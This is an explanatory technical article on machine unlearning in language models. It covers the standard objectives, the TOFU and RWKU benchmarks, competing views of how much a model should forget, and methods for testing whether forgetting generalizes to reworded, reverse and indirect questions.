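# How far language model unlearning generalizes beyond the texts it was trained on

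## Background: what unlearning trains on and what it is meant to remove

Machine unlearning methods remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. In large language models, that knowledge may be a private person's details, passages of a copyrighted book, or technical information that would help someone build a weapon. Data protection laws in the EU, the United States and China now recognize a right to be forgotten, which *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives as one reason developers need a way to delete the influence of particular training examples.

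A developer can train on only a finite collection of texts or questions, but any number of other wordings can elicit the same knowledge. Unlearning should therefore generalize to wordings, formats and languages outside the collection, but not to facts the model should keep.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

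$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. As an invented example, suppose a model answers a question about a writer with "He was born in 1947", and the five words have probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.55. If the probability of "1947" drops to 0.001 and the other four stay the same, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 800.

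Most tokens in an answer carry no fact. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. In a nine-token version, the facts are in "florist", "game" and "developer". Words such as "was" and "a" are so common that a model can often guess them without having memorized anything.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text:

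$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A low loss on a question-answer pair means that the model assigns the recorded answer a high probability. $L(D;\theta)$ denotes the average of this loss over a dataset $D$. Some implementations also divide each pair's loss by the length of its answer. The standard unlearning objectives are built mostly from $L$.

### Retraining, and what replaces it

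The cleanest way to remove the influence of some data is to train a new model from scratch on everything else. The result is a retain-only model, which some papers call the oracle. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to define the goal of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if the unwanted examples had never been in the training data.

Nobody retrains a large model each time a deletion request comes in, because the cost is prohibitive. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), who were among the first to study unlearning in language models, pointed out in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that this also leaves no retrained model to compare an unlearned one with. A model may also have learned a single fact from many documents, and a developer has to find them all to leave them out, which more computing power would not solve. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024),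 in *RWKU*, compare this search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Unlearning replaces retraining with a short round of further training on two collections. The forget set $D_F$ holds texts or question-answer pairs that express the unwanted knowledge. The retain set $D_R$ holds material that should keep the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged; in practice it is a small sample of what the model knows. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write the objective that most methods share as

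$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta; D_F) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta; D_R)$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ falls as the model moves away from the unwanted answers, and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ falls as the model does better on the retain set. The weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in which losses they use for $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $\mathcal{L}_R$.

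### The standard objectives

**Gradient ascent (GA)** is ordinary training with the sign reversed. It raises the loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = -L(D_F;\theta)$$

Each step lowers the probability of the recorded answers. The idea is that training lowered the loss on these answers, so raising it again should roughly undo what training did. In its plain form the method has no retain term. Its objective also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the updates continue even after the answer has become extremely unlikely. The model soon produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Yao and colleagues saw the same thing in a small model that they trained against harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it gave nonsense in reply to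 harmless questions too.

**GradDiff**, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -L(D_F;\theta) + L(D_R;\theta)$$

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws one random retain example for every forget example, so the computation grows with the amount to be forgotten rather than the size of the original training data. The forget term still has no lower bound.

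**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** supplies one. It comes from preference training, where a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better. NPO keeps only the worse answers, and the forget set provides them. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model as it was before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

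This can never go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with an extra weight on each example. If $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, the weight is

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r=1$ and $W=1$, so the first step of NPO is a step of gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a twenty-token answer has $r = 10^{-20}$ and a weight of about 0.02 once the probability of every token has dropped tenfold, so that example then has little effect on training. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the parameters drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Researchers usually add the retain loss $L(D_R;\theta)$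 to NPO as well.

**Refusal training** takes a different route. It keeps the forget-set questions, swaps every answer for a refusal such as "I don't know", and then trains in the normal direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refusal}}(\theta) = L(D_F^{\mathrm{idk}};\theta) + L(D_R;\theta)$$

$D_F^{\mathrm{idk}}$ is the forget set with the new answers, which Maini and colleagues pick from a hundred variants of "I don't know". The formula doesn't include the old answer, whose probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one and the refusal's share grows. The method also needs questions, whereas gradient ascent and NPO can work on running prose.

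Two other methods do not work by rewarding and punishing answers. RMU works on activations, the internal vectors from which a model computes its output. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how it pushes the activations for forget texts at one layer toward a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain texts near their original values. The task-vector method, one of thirteen compared in *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), changes the parameters directly. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, takes the difference between the new parameters and the old, and subtracts that difference from the original. Some newer objectives are designed with generalization in mind.

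In every formula above, the forget term is an average over the pairs in $D_F$, so a reworded question that is absent from $D_F$ contributes nothing to it. If the answer to that question also becomes less likely, it is because the same parameters produce the answers to both the original and the reworded question, and only an experiment can show how large the effect is. Researchers wanted this effect from early on. Yao and colleagues listed generalization to similar, unseen prompts among four goals for unlearning, along with effectiveness, preserved usefulness and low computing requirements. Wang and colleagues define unlearning so that the unlearned model must match the retain-only model on both the forget set and paraphrases of it.

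### Two benchmarks: invented authors and famous people

Much of the evidence on generalization comes from two public benchmarks, TOFU and RWKU, whose designs are close to opposites.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the pairs and fixed many details in advance, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. This was necessary because, in a trial version with looser instructions, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers".

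These authors cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data, so the experimenters first fine-tune the model on the 4,000 pairs, which is a brief extra round of training. They measured the result with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set is then 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs, made up of every pair about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

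With this arrangement, a retain-only model takes little compute to make, because experimenters only need to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the remaining authors. TOFU's main score for forgetting compares the unlearned model with this reference. For each forget question, kept in its trained wording, the benchmark computes how likely a set of false answers is relative to a paraphrase of the true answer. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. To measure what else the model has lost, TOFU includes questions about the other invented authors, real authors, and general world facts, in order of increasing distance from the target. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

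RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets knowledge that models already have. Jin and colleagues took a ranking of famous people, re-sorted it by Wikipedia page traffic, and kept the top 200 as targets. The benchmark supplies only the target, such as "Stephen King", and no forget or retain set. Jin and colleagues build their own forget set by having the original model write descriptions of the person.

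RWKU consists mostly of probes, which are test questions not used in the unlearning training. Of these, 13,131 are about the targets: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 that try to elicit the answer in other ways, including multiple choice, aliases, reversed questions and questions in French, German or Spanish. GPT-4 drafted them from Wikipedia, and the benchmark keeps only those that the model LLaMA 3 8B could answer. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts closely related to the target that the model should retain. When the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

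RWKU has no retain-only model, since producing one would mean pretraining again without any text that mentions King. Successful unlearning on this benchmark therefore means low scores on the target probes and high scores on the neighbour probes. It is unclear how low the target scores should be, because a model that had never read about King might still guess some answers correctly, and nobody can measure how many.

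The two groups also disagree about which targets are worth studying. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person with one Wikipedia article, and they doubted that forgetting a former president or a pop star has a clear meaning. Jin and colleagues preferred well-known people because a model already holds that knowledge without special preparation, which makes the test closer to a real deletion request. TOFU has the better reference model, while RWKU tests more natural knowledge, so a result that holds on both is stronger evidence than a result on only one.

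### One fact in seven forms

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use Stephen King's year of birth to show that a single fact can take many forms. They mention a statement, a question, a fill-in-the-blank item and a multiple-choice item, and the table lists three more.

| Form | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Stephen King was born in 1947. | The model continues "Stephen King was born in" with "1947" |
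| Question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The novelist Stephen King was born in the year ____. | 1947 |
| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A) 1939 B) 1947 C) 1952 D) 1958 | B |
| Reverse question | Which best-selling American horror novelist was born in 1947? | Stephen King |
| Indirect question | In what year was the author of *The Shining* born? | 1947 |
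| Translation | En quelle année Stephen King est-il né ? | 1947 |

The forms differ in more than wording. In the multiple-choice item, the model has to produce the letter B, a token that a forget set about King's birth may never contain. The reverse question gives the year and asks for the person, and it needs an extra clue to have one answer because many people share a birth year. The indirect question leaves out King's name, so the model has to work out who wrote *The Shining* before it can give the year. In the French version, the answer is the same four digits, but for most facts the words of the answer would change too.

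Suppose a developer trains on the second row alone, and the model afterwards replies to "When was Stephen King born?" that it does not know. The other rows now serve as probes. If the model still answers the fill-in-the-blank item with "1947", this is under-forgetting, because a question that should no longer reveal the target fact still does. If the model can no longer say who wrote *Carrie*, or in which year India became independent (also 1947), this is over-forgetting, because the model has lost knowledge outside the target. A model can show both faults at once. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which deals with hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, attributes both to a poor specification of what to unlearn, which leads a developer to "delete too little or too much information".

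Whether an answer counts as a fault, and which fault, depends on the target. If the target is King's birth year, a model that can no longer name the author of *Carrie* shows over-forgetting, but if the target is everything about King, this is what the developer wanted. The reverse and indirect questions are harder to classify even when the target is a single fact, because researchers disagree about how far forgetting should extend beyond the trained question.

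## Four views of how much should be forgotten

People who ask a developer to remove something from a model rarely say how far the removal should go. Suppose an architect named Anna Berg has multiple sclerosis, and a language model was trained on a newspaper article that reported her diagnosis. She wants the model to forget the diagnosis but still describe her buildings and career. The model was also trained on an interview in which she named a drug she takes, which doctors prescribe only for multiple sclerosis. The newspaper article is the only text that mentions her early training as a carpenter.

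Maini and colleagues call a request like this instance-level unlearning, because it concerns one answer about a person. TOFU and RWKU both have entity-level targets, which require the model to forget everything about a person. Berg's request is harder to specify, because it leaves open whether the model should also forget the name of the drug or the carpentry. Researchers hold four views of what forgetting requires, which lead to different answers.

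### Removing data and removing knowledge

A developer could read Berg's request as asking to remove either data or knowledge. Removing the data would leave the model as it would have been if it had never been trained on the article. Removing the knowledge would leave the model unable to tell anyone about her illness, wherever it learned of it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn that treating the two goals as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can achieve. They use the term "removal" for training data and "suppression" for a model's outputs.

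Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without any document that contains a certain phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and it may produce that number anyway. Conversely, a model can stop giving out the number while the documents still influence its parameters. Data also come in separate pieces that a developer can remove before training, but knowledge does not, because a model may infer it from many documents, none of which states it outright.

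Which goal matters depends on the complaint. If Berg objects that the article was used without her consent, removing the data may be enough. Bogen and colleagues note that later inferences about her may then be acceptable if they rest on data that the developer processed with proper consent. If she objects to strangers learning of her illness, the outputs are what matter. The law offers some support for both goals. The European right to be forgotten is formally a right to erasure, though its application to trained models is still debated. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should keep certain information out of its search results, but did not necessarily require the company to delete the underlying data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats suppression as the more practical aim, because true removal often means changing all of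 a model's parameters.

### Forgetting in every form of the question

Ye and colleagues base their case on the fact that developers cannot control how users phrase a question. They imagine a model that anyone can query but whose parameters stay hidden, and an adversary they describe as very weak. This person asks in plain language, in any format, without running an optimizer or garbling the prompt, much as an ordinary user would. If rewriting the question about Berg as multiple choice is enough to reveal the diagnosis, the developer has not protected her even from curious users. Ye and colleagues therefore want the probability of the correct answer to fall substantially, and by a consistent amount, in every question format.

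No forget set can list every form of a question, but Ye and colleagues point out that the concept behind the questions stays the same, so they want unlearning to act on the concept. Their method makes a model treat Stephen King as if he were someone else. For Berg this would remove too much, because the model would forget her buildings along with her illness. Their argument about forms still applies to a single fact, which can also be asked about in many ways.

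Wang and colleagues would have a model forget more. Their example is the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", with the answer "Prince William". They define an "unlearning scope" as everything the model should forget along with the trained question. Here it includes rewordings, versions with an alias such as "Charles Philip Arthur George", and the reversed relation, "Who is the father of Prince William?" It also includes a one-step inference, which asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The question of who wrote *Jane Eyre* is outside the scope.

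The reversed relation and the birthday are more than rewordings of the forgotten fact. Wang and colleagues argue that once the model has lost the link between the two men, it should not be able to use that link from either end or as a step in another task, even though the identity of William's father could be seen as a fact about William, which nobody asked to remove. A comparable question about Berg would be which part of the body her illness affects. The model may keep the fact that multiple sclerosis affects the nervous system, but it should no longer be able to connect her name to that fact.

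### Forgetting the facts that imply the target

The birthday question uses the forgotten fact to infer another, but a forgotten fact can also be inferred from others. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who gets these two facts out of the model can deduce the third, even if the model never states it. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. Their standard, deep unlearning, requires removing enough other facts that the target can no longer be deduced from those that remain.

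For Berg, the two facts are that she takes the drug and that doctors prescribe it only for multiple sclerosis. Deleting either one blocks the deduction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of facts can tie for the smallest to remove, and they prefer a method that keeps as many other facts as possible. That preference doesn't decide between the two options here, since each removes one fact. A sensible developer would still delete the fact that Berg takes the drug, because patients who ask about the drug need the model to know what it treats.

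The rule in the family example is also less certain than it looks, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Much real inference is uncertain in this way. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use the example of a company's chief executive. A model may no longer state who holds the post, but it may still know that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Each clue adds some support. Wei and colleagues therefore replace strict deduction with a score and a limit:

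$$f(G, e) \le \gamma$$

Here $e$ is the target fact, $G$ is the network of facts the model still holds, each with the model's confidence in it, and $f$ measures how strongly a capable judge could infer $e$ from $G$. The target counts as forgotten if this score is at most $\gamma$. Checking only whether the model still states the target is a special case in which $G$ contains no other facts. Wei and colleagues regard that check as too weak because a person can ask the model about related facts one by one and infer the target from them.

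This standard is demanding and can conflict with the other half of Berg's request. Suppose she once took six months' leave from her firm and now speaks at fundraising dinners for neurology research. Both facts are weak clues to her illness, but they are also part of the public career she wants the model to keep. The lower the developer sets $\gamma$, the more of that career the model has to forget. The result also depends on the judge, because a better reasoner can infer more from the same clues.

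A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) compares basic facts to axioms and derived ones to theorems. A model that has forgotten what a cat is can get the concept back if a user defines it in terms the model still understands. The paper concludes that a developer also has to suppress attempts to reintroduce forgotten knowledge in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as that of Wei and colleagues, also requires that the model's hidden activations no longer reveal the fact.

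### Matching a model that never saw the forget set

On a third view, unlearning should not remove what the model knows about the drug in Berg's interview. Only the article had to be removed, and a model that had never read it would still know about the drug. Maini and colleagues state the ultimate goal as a model indistinguishable from the retain-only model. Whatever the retain-only model would know or work out should stay.

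Under this standard, the right behaviour on any question is whatever the retain-only model does, so nobody has to decide whether forgetting should cover aliases, reversed relations or chains of inference. The standard also sets how much the model should still know about the target, whereas the views discussed so far treat less knowledge as better. TOFU's statistical test checks for a difference in either direction, so a model that avoids the true answer more strongly than the retain-only model also scores badly. Zhang and colleagues used the same measure to test NPO.

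*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) formalizes the idea. Unlearning must remove the marginal information in the forget data, meaning whatever the retain data do not already supply. An observer who sees the model's outputs should hardly be able to tell whether training included the forget data. The odds that these data were excluded rather than included must stay between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, so for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they lie between about 0.90 and 1.11.

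The standard works well for a private person who appears in one article, because the data contain nothing else about that person. It works less well when a fact appears in many places. A model trained without one sentence about Prince Charles's son would still learn the fact from thousands of others. Wang and colleagues combine the retain-only model with their wide unlearning scope, but the two agree only if the fact can't be learned from the remaining data.

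Bogen and colleagues raise a related difficulty. How well retraining works depends on the choice of what to leave out, which can be close to arbitrary. If someone asks a developer to remove their photographs, it is unclear whether this includes family pictures, or pictures in which they stand in the background. Bogen and colleagues also describe a case much like Berg's, in which a developer retrains a model without any data about a certain person, but the model has learned from many similar people. A user types in the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers their health status. A defender of the retain-only standard can accept this because the deleted data played no part in the inference, but that may not reassure the person concerned. Bogen and colleagues point out that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a business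 uses it to build a profile of someone.

### Drawing the boundary with both datasets

All three of these views take the target as given. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ask how training could convey that target to the model. Suppose that the forget questions all concern the 1986 Challenger disaster and contain the word "Challenger". A model could satisfy the training objective on all of them by forgetting the disaster, by forgetting the whole space shuttle, or by breaking down whenever the word appears. A retain question about the shuttle's first flight rules out forgetting the shuttle, and one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean, rules out breaking down at the word. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

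Peleg and colleagues call the task asymmetric. The model must forget a few facts under every possible question about them, including reverse and indirect questions, which is also the goal of Ye and colleagues. It must keep everything else it knows, which nobody can list, so a developer can only pick examples that mark the boundary between what to forget and what to keep where training is most likely to misplace it. One topic in their dataset, SUITE, closely resembles Berg's request. The model has to forget Steve Jobs's medical history, and the nearest retain questions are about his biography and career.

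This argument is about how to convey a boundary to a model, not where the boundary should lie. The decision to put Berg's drug in the forget set or the retain set still has to come from Berg, the law or one of the other views. Peleg and colleagues also claim that the choice of training data affects the result at least as much as the choice of method, which could be true whichever boundary the developer prefers.

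### Where the views disagree about Berg

Under all four views, the model should not reveal the diagnosis when a user rewords the question, as long as the article was the model's only source for it. The views differ on the cases below.

| What the model knows | Forget every form | Forget implying facts | Match the retain-only model | Draw the boundary with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis, if a second article outside the forget set also reports it | Goes | Goes | Stays | Goes |
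| The drug that Berg takes | Stays | Goes, unless the model forgets what the drug treats | Stays | Depends on the set the developer puts it in |
| Her training as a carpenter, which only the deleted article mentions | Stays | Stays | Goes | Depends on the set the developer puts it in |

A defender of the retain-only standard could fairly say that the developer should have added the second article to the forget set, but then success depends on finding every document that states the fact. For someone like Berg, who wants only her diagnosis forgotten, the standard also leads to over-forgetting. A model that still remembers her carpentry training differs from one that never read the article, so the standard counts that memory as incomplete unlearning, even though she wants her career to stay known.

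### Disagreements about the goal and about facts

Experiments cannot settle all of this. Law and values determine whether the developer wrongs Berg when a model infers her illness from an interview she gave freely, how confident a guess must be before it counts as disclosure, and how much knowledge of her career the model may lose to make guessing harder. The answers may reasonably differ from one target to another. With instructions for building a weapon, the source document hardly matters, and the natural goal is to remove the knowledge. A person who never consented to the use of a document may care more about the document than about the knowledge in it.

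Other disagreements concern how models behave. Maini and colleagues, for example, are optimistic that developers can remove facts from models without much damage if the facts appear only a few times in the training data. Wei and colleagues expect related facts to survive unlearning and give the target away. Experiments can test such expectations, and the main factual questions are these:

- Does forgetting carry over from the trained questions to rewordings, other formats and other languages?
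- Does training against a text weaken the fact it expresses, or mostly the probability of its particular words?
- After a model has lost a fact, does it still hold enough related facts to reveal it, and how much else disappears if those go too?
- Which other facts does a model lose by accident, and does the loss follow meaning, shared words or the form of the question?
- Does it matter whether the model learned the fact from one text or many, and during pretraining or later?
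- How much do more varied forget and retain data improve generalization, compared with a better training objective?

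## How to test forgetting on questions the training never used

A model's answers to the questions used in unlearning can't show whether it has forgotten the facts, because it may have learned to avoid those questions while retaining the facts. A tester needs new questions about the same facts and a fair way to score the answers.

### Building a probe set

Peleg and colleagues' SUITE dataset is a good example of how to build a probe set. It has four topics for a model to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history, and Britney Spears's conservatorship, which legally put other people in charge of her affairs.

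Testing starts with a list of atomic facts, each small enough that a short answer either contains it or does not. For example, one atomic fact is that the Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The disaster as a whole is too broad, since a model could forget only part of it. Peleg and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to extract 25 facts per topic, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand.

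A tester should also check what the model knew before unlearning, because it can't forget an answer it never knew. The model used in most of their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, could give 92% of the Challenger facts in reply to at least one wording of a direct question. Like RWKU, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses this check as a filter, keeping only facts that the original model knows, as shown by its answers and confidence.

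Each fact then becomes a direct, a reverse and an indirect question. Other questions test whether the model has kept what it should.

| Type of question | Example from SUITE | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Whether the model gives the fact when the question names the topic |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Whether the model can get from the fact back to the topic |
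| Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | Whether the model gives the fact when it has to work out the topic |
| Nearby retained fact | In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight? | Whether the loss has spread to related facts |
| Syntactic control | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? | Whether the loss has spread to questions with the same sentence pattern |
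| Lexical control | What is the approximate depth of "Challenger" Deep in feet? | Whether the loss has spread to other uses of the same word |

Tests also need to vary the wording of each question. SUITE has 15 variants of every forget question, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank items, which makes 1,125 test items for the 25 facts of one topic. The testers also ask the model each item a second time, after three questions about retained facts, because a model that has just answered questions is more likely to keep answering.

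Test wordings have to be kept separate from training wordings, and avoiding exact copies isn't enough. If the same language model writes both sets, its consistent style could make the test questions closely resemble the training questions. Peleg and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro to write the test variants. They also kept all indirect questions out of the training data.

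*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter separation between training and test questions. A small model wrote four probes for each of 184 TOFU facts using only the original question and answer, without access to the question templates behind the unlearning method or any unlearned model's output. The researchers froze their unlearned models before the test, so they could not tune the models to the probes.

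A tester who rewrites questions freely can't tell which change of wording mattered. To control for this, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use 25 types of paraphrase from a linguistic classification in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, such as changing a modal verb or adding a subordinate clause. Their benchmark also covers 174 combinations of language and script.

A model that answers nothing would pass every forget test, so the probe set also needs facts the model should retain, at graded distances from the target. SUITE arranges these facts in 16 tiers. Tier 0 holds other facts about the shuttle Challenger, the next tiers cover similar subjects such as the Columbia disaster, and later tiers cover more distant accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers are used only for testing. A language model proposed the ordering and people corrected it, so the tiers are an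 informed estimate of how close the facts are, and the facts may be related differently in the unlearned model.

### What narrow probes hid

To test how much the extra question types matter, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster with direct questions only. They copied the design of a dataset by Singh and colleagues, in which 18 of the 20 questions about the disaster name the shuttle. The forget set had 400 items, consisting of the 25 direct questions and their variants. The table gives the worst-case forget rate, which is the share of facts that the model reveals under at least one wording. The middle column counts a fact if the model reveals it in answer to either a direct or an indirect question. JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, trains the model toward a fixed refusal.

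| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% |

With 25 facts, each one is worth four percentage points. The model unlearned with RMU revealed only one fact on direct questions, so a tester who asked nothing else would have judged the forgetting nearly perfect. Adding indirect questions raised the total to 20. With NPO, direct questions recovered four facts, and adding indirect ones raised the total to seven, while its rate on reverse questions was 92%. Small differences in the table, such as the one between GradDiff's 12% and 8%, amount to a single fact, and all the figures are for one topic and one small model. RMU's increase from one fact to 20 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

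The reverse results are harder to interpret. Reverse questions ask for the topic, so the 25 questions about the disaster have much the same answer. A model can name the Challenger when someone mentions a space shuttle that broke apart, even if it no longer knows that this happened 73 seconds into the flight. A rate of 100% therefore shows that the model still recognizes the event from its details, but not that it could recall all 25 of them. The indirect questions are better evidence that the model still knows the facts, because it has to produce the detail.

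SUITE could still miss other question types. Peleg and colleagues tried questions in French and Spanish, role-playing prompts and other known tricks on models that had trained on the full dataset. These raised the worst-case rate by at most two points, which suggests that the three question types had already elicited most of what can be extracted from such models.

### Deciding whether an answer contains the fact

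Many benchmarks score answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words a reply shares with the recorded answer in the same order. Suppose the recorded answer is "It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff". A model that replies "It broke apart 37 seconds after liftoff" matches six of the seven words and scores 0.86, although the time is wrong. The reply "A minute and thirteen seconds into the flight" is right, but shares only the word "seconds" and scores 0.14. Judged by these scores, the first model would seem to remember the fact and the second to have forgotten it.

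Singh and colleagues replaced the ROUGE score with a judge, a second language model that is given the question, the recorded answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct or incorrect. They compared both measures with human verdicts on 360 replies from unlearned models. ROUGE-L matched the human verdicts poorly, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched them almost perfectly. The six people were unanimous on 96.7% of the replies. But they had seen the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have drawn them toward it. On RWKU, switching from ROUGE to the judge changed the ranking of unlearning methods.

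Judges do best when asked narrow questions. In *REDaCT* (2026), two judges from different companies gave each answer to a forget-set question one of four labels, and they agreed on 94 of 100 answers. In the study by Peleg and colleagues, a judge and human raters disagreed about whether a reply was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases.

Verdicts on general quality are much less stable. When Peleg and colleagues asked their judge which of two replies was better and then swapped the order, its verdicts were inconsistent in 55% of cases, excluding those it called a tie both times. They count a win only if the judge picks the same reply in both orders. *GRACE* (2026) compared three judges on six aspects of unlearned models' replies. Agreement was strong on five, but only 0.45 on "deviation quality", where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge's verdict on whether "73"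 appears in an answer is therefore more trustworthy than its rating of how well a model declined to answer.

### Measuring what remains, and comparing methods fairly

A yes-or-no verdict misses partial changes. The right answer may have become less likely and still be the model's first choice, or it may have dropped to second place and remain easy to recover. Skow and colleagues measure the probability of the recorded answer instead, adjusted for its length, and place it between two reference models. Their residual access is

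$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - p_{\mathrm{retain\text{-}only}}}{p_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuned}} - p_{\mathrm{retain\text{-}only}}}$$

where each $p$ is an average over the probes of one kind, and the fine-tuned model is the one that learned the facts and has not yet unlearned them. Suppose the unlearned model gives the recorded answers an average probability of 0.24, the retain-only model 0.10 and the fine-tuned model 0.80. Then

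$$R = \frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

so a fifth of what the model gained by learning the facts is still there. At $R=0$ the unlearned model matches the retain-only model, and at $R=1$ unlearning has achieved nothing. A negative value means that the answer has become less likely than it would be for a model that never saw the fact.

The measure accounts for guessing, since the retain-only model can guess too. But it requires a retain-only model, which limits it to benchmarks such as TOFU. It is also unreliable when the fine-tuned and retain-only models have similar scores. If they score 0.12 and 0.10 on one type of probe, a shift of only 0.01 in the unlearned model's score changes $R$ by 0.5.

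To compare how far forgetting generalizes, methods must first have forgotten the questions they trained on equally well. A method that has unlearned too much may do well on every test of forgetting because the model now produces gibberish, and one that has barely started unlearning will seem to preserve other knowledge. Skow and colleagues save the model at short intervals during unlearning and test the first version that has closed 95% of the gap between the fine-tuned and retain-only models. When a method trains in several languages, the gap must close by 95% on average and by at least 90% in each. With the figures above, the 95% mark is a probability of 0.135.

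In the Challenger table, direct questions still recovered 16% of the facts after unlearning with NPO but only 4% after RMU. Peleg and colleagues could have matched the two methods by raising NPO's learning rate, but at the rate that brought NPO down to 4%, the model's replies to ordinary requests scored only about 5% against the original model's, where 50% would mean equal quality. So the two methods could not be compared at equal forgetting without badly damaging the NPO model.

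### Why worst-case rates need a reference

Taking the worst case makes sense for privacy, because a single leaked answer is enough to do the harm. It also gives the model many chances to guess. Suppose a model knows nothing about a fact and has a 5% chance of hitting on the right answer each time. If its guesses on 15 wordings are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{15} \approx 0.54$$

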